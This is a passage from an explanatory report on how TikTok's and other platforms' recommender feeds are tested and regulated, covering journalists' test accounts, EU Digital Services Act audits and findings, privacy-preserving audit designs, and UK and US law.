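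*Young TikTok users quickly encounter problematic posts, researchers say* (Maheshwari) reported that CCDH's 2022 test of TikTok used eight accounts posing as 13-year-olds. TikTok showed accounts that watched and liked videos about body image and mental health another such video every 39 seconds on average. That figure included recovery and educational videos because the researchers could not always determine a video's intent, according to The Independent's *TikTok’s ‘thermonuclear’ algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users*. A platform that demoted harmful videos and promoted helpful ones could therefore have produced the same figure. In 2026, CCDH judged videos against TikTok's own rules, which makes the result easier to interpret. But TikTok should remove videos that break its rules, so finding one in a feed shows a failure of moderation as well as of ranking.

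Journalists have run smaller versions of the same test. *Self-harm, eating disorders, golly dolls and Bernard Manning*, by Hand for the British radio station LBC, describes two TikTok accounts set up as 13-year-olds. The girl's account searched once for "skinny" and received videos glorifying anorexia within minutes. The boy's account only watched what TikTok suggested and still received sexual material. TikTok said that it removes 99% of harmful content before anyone reports it. That figure does not show how often TikTok recommends a harmful video before removing it, and it does not cover harmful videos that nobody reports or removes.

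El País' *Un día en el TikTok de un adolescente de 13 años* (2026) describes similar results from accounts aged 13 and 15. Six mental health experts reviewed the videos and considered them dangerous for vulnerable teenagers. The article was published just after the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's parental controls and screen-time tools did not seem to reduce risks effectively. Because the LBC and El País tests used only two accounts each, they can show that such feeds occur but not how often.

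### When engagement outweighs the penalty

A platform can apply a penalty exactly as promised and still show harmful posts first to the people most drawn to them. Suppose each user's best harmless video scores 0.05, and the platform halves the score of a video promoting extreme dieting. The dieting video still ranks above the harmless ones for any user for whom it scored more than 0.10 before the penalty.

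| User (invented) | Score of dieting video before penalty | Score after penalty | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly interested | 0.06 | 0.03 | Harmless video |
| Strongly interested | 0.12 | 0.06 | Dieting video |

For the second user, the harmless video would rank first only if the multiplier were below about 0.42. Higher weights on replies or viewing time could widen the gap if dieting videos attract more of both.

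Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them (The Verge). A penalty on borderline posts therefore has to outweigh the extra engagement they attract. Facebook also chose a weaker penalty to protect usage after its "bad for the world" test. An auditor who tests only new or passive accounts could find that harmful posts have almost disappeared, because the penalty is strong enough for users with little interest in them.

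## Audits and investigations required by law

In most of the tests described so far, the company decided how much outsiders could see. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators, auditors and some researchers a legal right to see more. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

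### What the DSA demands of ranking

The DSA requires platforms to disclose information, give users choices and manage risks, but no article specifies what a platform's ranking should maximise. These duties differ in how directly they concern the scoring rule.

| Article | What the platform must do | What this can reveal about the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Describe the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language, and let users switch where it offers several options | Which signals matter most and why, but not their weights |
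| 34 | Assess at least once a year how its design, including its recommender, contributes to systemic risks | Which harms the company thinks its ranking may cause |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Little directly, but it can force a change to the objective |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | Whatever the auditor decides to test |
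| 38 | Offer at least one feed that does not use profiling | Nothing about the main feed, apart from a comparison |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom regulators have vetted | Potentially predictions, weights and experimental results |

A disclosure under Article 27 can fit many different scoring rules. In the invented example of the holiday photograph and the political jab, reply weights of 2 and 4 ranked the two in opposite orders, yet a company could truthfully write "replies count for more than likes" in either case.

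Article 38 gives users the option of a feed without profiling, but few take it. An EU official put the share of TikTok users who do at 0.2%, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure*, a Romanian report that cites Politico. That share may understate how many would prefer such a feed, because people tend to keep default settings. In Meta's test of hidden like counts, far more people kept the setting when it was the default than switched it on themselves.

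The Commission itself has the broadest powers. It can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises, order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to examine them. An investigator could therefore read the recommender's weights and the results of internal A/B tests. The public normally learns only what the Commission chooses to publish in its announcements and decisions.

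### How the first auditors tested recommenders

Companies published the first yearly audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how six companies' auditors checked compliance with Articles 27 and 38. The DSA leaves several key terms undefined, so some companies gave their auditors definitions.

TikTok defined "main parameters" as "broad categories of signals", namely information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. Almost every recommender uses all three. Viewing time and the "Not Interested" button both count as interactions, so a description could satisfy TikTok's definition without disclosing which takes priority when they conflict. Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users, while Pinterest described a pop-up that users could reach with one click. TikTok's definition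 of the same phrase is blacked out in the published report.

The auditors' methods varied as much as the definitions.

| Company | What the auditor did to check user choice or the feed without profiling |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Questioned managers and checked that the options existed and were easy to reach |
| Pinterest | Read model documentation and code to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the parameters |
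| Snap | Read code and documentation, and checked that the company had followed its own approval process |
| TikTok | Walked through the controls and concluded that they changed the recommender's behaviour |
| YouTube | Read code and compared recommendations before and after changing a setting |
| X | Relied on public information and internal documents, after cutting back planned tests |

X's auditor blamed the reduced testing on a lack of available experts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers YouTube's audit the most robust because the auditor examined what the recommender produced. Reading code can confirm that a preference reaches the model, but the preference may still have almost no influence on the model's output.

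A before-and-after comparison also needs a control. Suppose 60 of 100 recommended videos stay the same when a user refreshes the page without changing a setting. If 55 stay the same after the user changes one, the setting may have done very little, even though 45 videos are new. Twin accounts, which bot audits use to measure ordinary variation, would show how much of the change came from the setting. A pass-or-fail audit can also miss partial effects, such as those Mozilla found for YouTube's user controls.

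Even a perfect test of compliance with Articles 27 and 38 would not address the second gap. It could show that TikTok describes its signals correctly and that its switches work, but the feed those signals produce could still serve users badly. Articles 34 and 35 cover that problem.

### Why the 2026 audits leave gaps

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December, when it was still incomplete. Many auditors had declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating, saying that regulators held information the auditors could not obtain. KPMG gave no view on TikTok's protection of minors or its transparency duties. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the Chinese online shop Shein, including how Shein explains its recommender and lets users change it.

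Auditors' caution is understandable when the evidence is confidential, but it makes the audits least informative about the issues that most worry regulators. TikTok has been under investigation since February 2024. In that time the Commission has published preliminary findings, but the public has had no independent opinion on some of the same areas.

The risk assessments have also become harder to compare from year to year. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one report that is 45% shorter than the two it replaced. Several companies changed how they score risk, so a fall from "high" to "medium" may reflect a new scale rather than a safer feed.

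Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. AliExpress rated fraud on its marketplace as very low, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that the company had not shown that its safeguards were effective enough. This is evidence that the audit system is more than a formality. It also suggests that auditors are more useful when they ask for evidence that safeguards work than when they check that procedures exist.

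### TikTok's assessment of its own feed

In its risk assessment for 2025, TikTok acknowledges that repeated recommendations can do harm even when each video is within the company's rules. It calls such material "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how the company reached its rating of the risk.

TikTok rated extended use, concentrated content, social comparison and dangerous challenges together as one broad category, with a risk of "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. A reader can't tell how much the recommender contributes to either rating. Isola notes that the assessment also gives little information about what users see after an initial video, such as how often similar ones follow or whether they become more extreme.

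TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, designed to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok does not state how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removals can't show whether dispersion works.

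A test of dispersion would also have to measure the order of videos separately from their number. Suppose 30 of every 100 videos in a feed are about sadness, often five or six in a row. A rule against showing two in succession would end the runs but could leave all 30 in the feed. An auditor who counted only the runs would report complete success even if the feed contained as many videos about sadness as before.

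### The findings of February and November 2026

The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The February findings covered features that encourage people to keep using the app, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), rewarding people with constant new content can put their brains into "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive system 1 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

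The Commission said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kohavi and colleagues had recommended a similar metric, sessions per user, as a measure of satisfaction. Frequent visits could reflect compulsive use or satisfaction, so a regulator needs further evidence to distinguish them, for example by asking people whether they had meant to open the app.

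TikTok told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". The second set of findings, in July, concerned the protection of minors' accounts. A senior official quoted in AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) said the February case focused on features such as notifications, while the third case is about the algorithm itself.

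The Commission announced the third set on 6 November. Its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok broke Article 34 by failing to assess this risk adequately, and Article 35 by failing to reduce it.

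According to the technology-law body SCL, the Commission criticised TikTok's measures to diversify recommendations for not sufficiently reducing how often people see similar videos. It also said that user controls may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than an explicit request to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

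Chan (2026) reported in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that they distorted how its platform works and that users already have direct control over what they see. The company can now examine the Commission's files, answer the findings and offer changes. It may avoid a fine if the Commission accepts those changes, as happened in an earlier case about advertising transparency. The findings remain accusations until there is a final decision.

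### How strong the evidence is

Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that they deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. The case therefore concerns ranking rather than moderation.

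Officials kept the details of their methods secret so that platforms could not adapt to them. The risk is real, since Meta reportedly removed scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the sample. If the 20,000 videos came from test accounts, the amount of information they provide depends heavily on the number of accounts. With the within-account correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, 200 accounts with 100 videos each would provide as much information as about 3,400 independent videos, but 20 accounts with 1,000 each would provide only as much as about 390.

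One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is reasonable for the claim that the system keeps recommending similar videos, because testers can see that in its outputs. The claim that viewing time outweighs the "Not Interested" button is about the operational objective, so testing it requires either internal documents or an experiment in which the two signals conflict.

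Kaplan and colleagues ran such an experiment, and its result seems to conflict with the Commission's. The button sharply reduced cooking videos even though the accounts had watched each one. But those accounts pressed it after every cooking video they saw, and the test covered only the next 200 videos. Officials told Martin that the button stops working after a while, which a test of that length might not detect. The topics also differed from the Commission's.

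A researcher could test this by having some accounts press the button once, others every time and others never, while all of them watch the same kind of video for at least 1,000 recommendations. If the topic stayed rare in the feeds of accounts that pressed once, that would be evidence against the Commission's claim. If it returned within a few hundred videos, both findings could be right.

TikTok may already hold better evidence about dispersion than any outside test could provide. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022, was in that group. His case does not establish what the changes would have prevented. But if TikTok assigned people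 to the group at random, comparing their feeds with other users' feeds would directly measure how much the changes reduced repetition.

### What disabling viewing time would do

EU officials say no regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before this case. In the terms used earlier, the Commission claims that TikTok over-optimised a proxy, at least for people drawn to distressing subjects. The proposal to disable viewing time as a ranking signal would change the scoring rule itself, not just the warnings and switches around it.

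The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work. A video gets 0.01 points for each expected second of viewing and 5 points for a like. The viewer is expected to watch a body-image video for 40 seconds, with a 2% chance of liking it and a 3% chance of pressing "Not Interested". For a hobby video, the figures are 20 seconds, 4% and 0.5%.

| Scoring rule (invented) | Body-image video | Hobby video | Shown first |
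|---|---|---|---|
| "Not Interested" costs 2 points | 0.44 | 0.39 | Body image |
| "Not Interested" costs 5 points | 0.35 | 0.375 | Hobby |
| Viewing time disabled, "Not Interested" costs 2 points | 0.04 | 0.19 | Hobby |
| As above, but the user has a 6% chance of liking the body-image video | 0.24 | 0.19 | Body image |

For a viewer who watches without liking, either increasing the penalty or removing viewing time as a signal is enough. The last row represents a person who presses like on these videos, perhaps because they feel understood. Removing viewing time does not help that person, and the Commission counts likes among the signals that feed the loop.

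"Disable" could also mean two things. TikTok could set the weight on viewing time to zero but still use viewing history to predict who will press like, so lingering on a video would continue to shape the feed. Or it could remove viewing time from the model's inputs and from retrieval as well, which would stop the feed from responding to what people watch.

The stricter version is easier to falsify than most official promises about ranking, because an outsider could test it without seeing any code. Two groups of accounts would behave identically, except that one would linger on a topic. If the promise holds, their feeds should be the same. With about 230 accounts per group, 100 videos per account and the correlation assumed above, an audit that found the topic in 10% of both feeds could rule out a difference larger than roughly 1.3 percentage points.

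Relying less on viewing time and more on likes and comments could make TikTok's feed worse for many people. Likes and comments are much rarer than viewing records, so TikTok would know little about the preferences of someone who never presses anything. Masood and colleagues found that users' ratings soon dropped when a program secretly removed a few of TikTok's chosen videos. On X, replies matched people's stated values poorly, so replacing viewing time with comments might only exchange one bad proxy for another. The case for the change is strongest for sensitive subjects, where misreading a long view can do serious harm. TikTok could test it on those subjects first and ask users how they feel after several weeks.

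The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. A platform could stop relying solely on engagement by adding a survey prediction with a tiny weight, which would hardly change the order of its feeds.

### The investigations of X and Meta

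The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about the recommender and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve records of further changes until the end of 2025. In January 2026 it extended the case to X's switch to ranking based on Grok. Records like these could show what X's published code cannot, such as whether engineers intervened in a particular week.

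In December 2025, X was fined €120 million under the DSA over its blue check marks, its advertising library and its treatment of researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not concern its ranking. According to Scott and Jahangir, X's 2026 risk report discusses AI-made intimate images mostly as a danger from material created elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating images that Grok produced. A company can therefore be candid about a type of harm in its risk assessment and still say little about its own part in it.

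Meta faces a case much like TikTok's first one. In July 2026 the Commission told it to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram, as AFP reported. Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, opened its own investigation in 2026. Under the DSA, national regulators and the Commission can both enforce Article 27, but only the Commission can enforce Articles 34, 35 and 38 against the largest platforms. Ireland can therefore decide whether Meta explains its ranking and lets people choose between the options it offers, but not whether Meta has done enough about the risks the ranking creates.

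### Data for researchers

Article 40 lets outside researchers study the same risks through two routes. One covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts, which platforms must make available to qualified researchers without undue delay. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do so, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026).

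The other route, open since 29 October 2025, covers private data. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, their data security and the project's relevance to systemic risks. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. In the detailed rules, examples of what researchers might request include data used to personalise recommendations and results of A/B tests. Companies choose which results to publish, and access to complete sets of experiments would address this weakness in the published record. Platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create security problems, so the value of this route depends on how regulators respond.

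Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023) proposed a way to query the ranking without handing over either the model or anyone's personal data. They call it platform-supported auditing, and it works in four steps:

1. The auditor gives the platform a piece of content and a list of users, divided into groups such as men and women.
2. The platform calculates the relevance score that its own ranking system gives the content for each of those users.
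3. The platform adds random noise to a summary of the scores, such as the number of users in each score range.
4. The auditor compares the noisy summaries for the two groups.

The noise satisfies differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, M is the noisy procedure and S is any set of possible results, then:

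P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. One standard method for releasing a count adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. Suppose 20% of a group score above some threshold. For 100 users, the count is about 20 and the sampling error is 4, so the added noise is large enough to obscure the result. For 10,000 users, the count is about 2,000 and the sampling error is 40, and the noise raises the total error only to 42. Imana and colleagues calculated that, for the fairness measure they studied, privacy would require about four times as many users in typical conditions and at most 6.34 times as many.

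This design measures the operational objective more directly than a bot audit does, because the auditor sees scores before the candidate pool and competing posts affect the outcome. If men and women received an advertisement at different rates, the auditor could tell whether the relevance score was a cause. The same interface could in principle test for over-optimisation by comparing the scores of many posts with independent quality ratings. Its weakness is that the auditor can't tell from the scores alone whether the platform used its live model. Verifying that would need random checks against real feeds or the cryptographic proofs described earlier.

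### Audits that reassure without testing

A platform chooses and pays its own auditor, and often supplies the definitions used in the audit. Critics call a review "audit-washing" when it lends a company legitimacy without examining what its system does. Meßmer and Degeling warned of this in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) and proposed building each audit around risk scenarios. The auditor first works out how the platform and its recommender operate, then describes specific ways someone could be harmed, chooses measurements for each, and evaluates the results.

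An audit of TikTok might test a scenario in which a 15-year-old watches several weight-loss videos and the feed fills with similar ones. The auditor could measure the share of such videos after 200 recommendations, with and without dispersion, and after the user presses "Not Interested". If the auditor set a maximum share in advance, such as 5%, TikTok could fail the test. Repeating the same test every year would show whether the feed had improved, even if the company had changed its risk ratings.

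A company that knows the scenarios can improve its results on those cases alone, which would be another form of adversarial Goodhart. An auditor can limit this by publishing the type of harm and the pass mark while keeping the accounts, topics and dates secret. Scenarios also reveal only the harms that somebody thought of, so they work best alongside complaints, surveys and researchers' own projects.

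### Britain's rules on feeds

The British Online Safety Act of 2023 is more specific about what a recommender should do. Under codes of practice from Ofcom, the regulator, services whose recommenders pose a serious enough risk should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also exclude, or rank much lower, some other harmful material, such as bullying. These duties took effect in July 2025. A company may use other methods if it can show that they meet the law's requirements.

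Under another measure, certain services that test ranking changes on their users should also record whether a change exposes people to more illegal content. This measure covers the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change but, like the DSA's investigative powers, does not give the public the results. Ofcom can also require a company to demonstrate its algorithms in real time or run a test, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

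Courts have so far left the British system mostly unchanged. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged rules that sort services into categories partly by whether they have a content recommender, but the High Court rejected the challenge in August 2025.

### American laws and the First Amendment

American states have concentrated on children. In 2024, California and New York both passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. These laws target personalised ranking regardless of what it maximises, so they could cover a feed tuned to survey answers as well as one tuned to viewing time. New York's restrictions do not take effect until 180 days after its attorney general completes the detailed rules.

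Companies argue that such laws violate constitutional free speech protections. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of California's 2024 law to stand, because whether a feed expresses anything depends on how that feed works. In November 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a ban on potentially addictive features for users under 16, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

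A California law required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, an appeals court found in 2024 that this part of the law probably compelled speech unconstitutionally, and the state later agreed not to enforce it. Minnesota's 2024 law instead requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and to publish the results of product experiments on 1,000 or more users. These disclosures would give outsiders some of the evidence that they now get mainly from leaks.

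US states have also used settlements. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to limit teenagers' time on the app. EU officials told Martin that this agreement addresses the recommender in less depth than their own case does.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. The majority expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that defends its ranking as editorial judgement may therefore need evidence of what the system optimises to show that the ranking reflects such judgement, and a state that argues the feed merely responds to behaviour would need similar evidence to rebut the company's claim.
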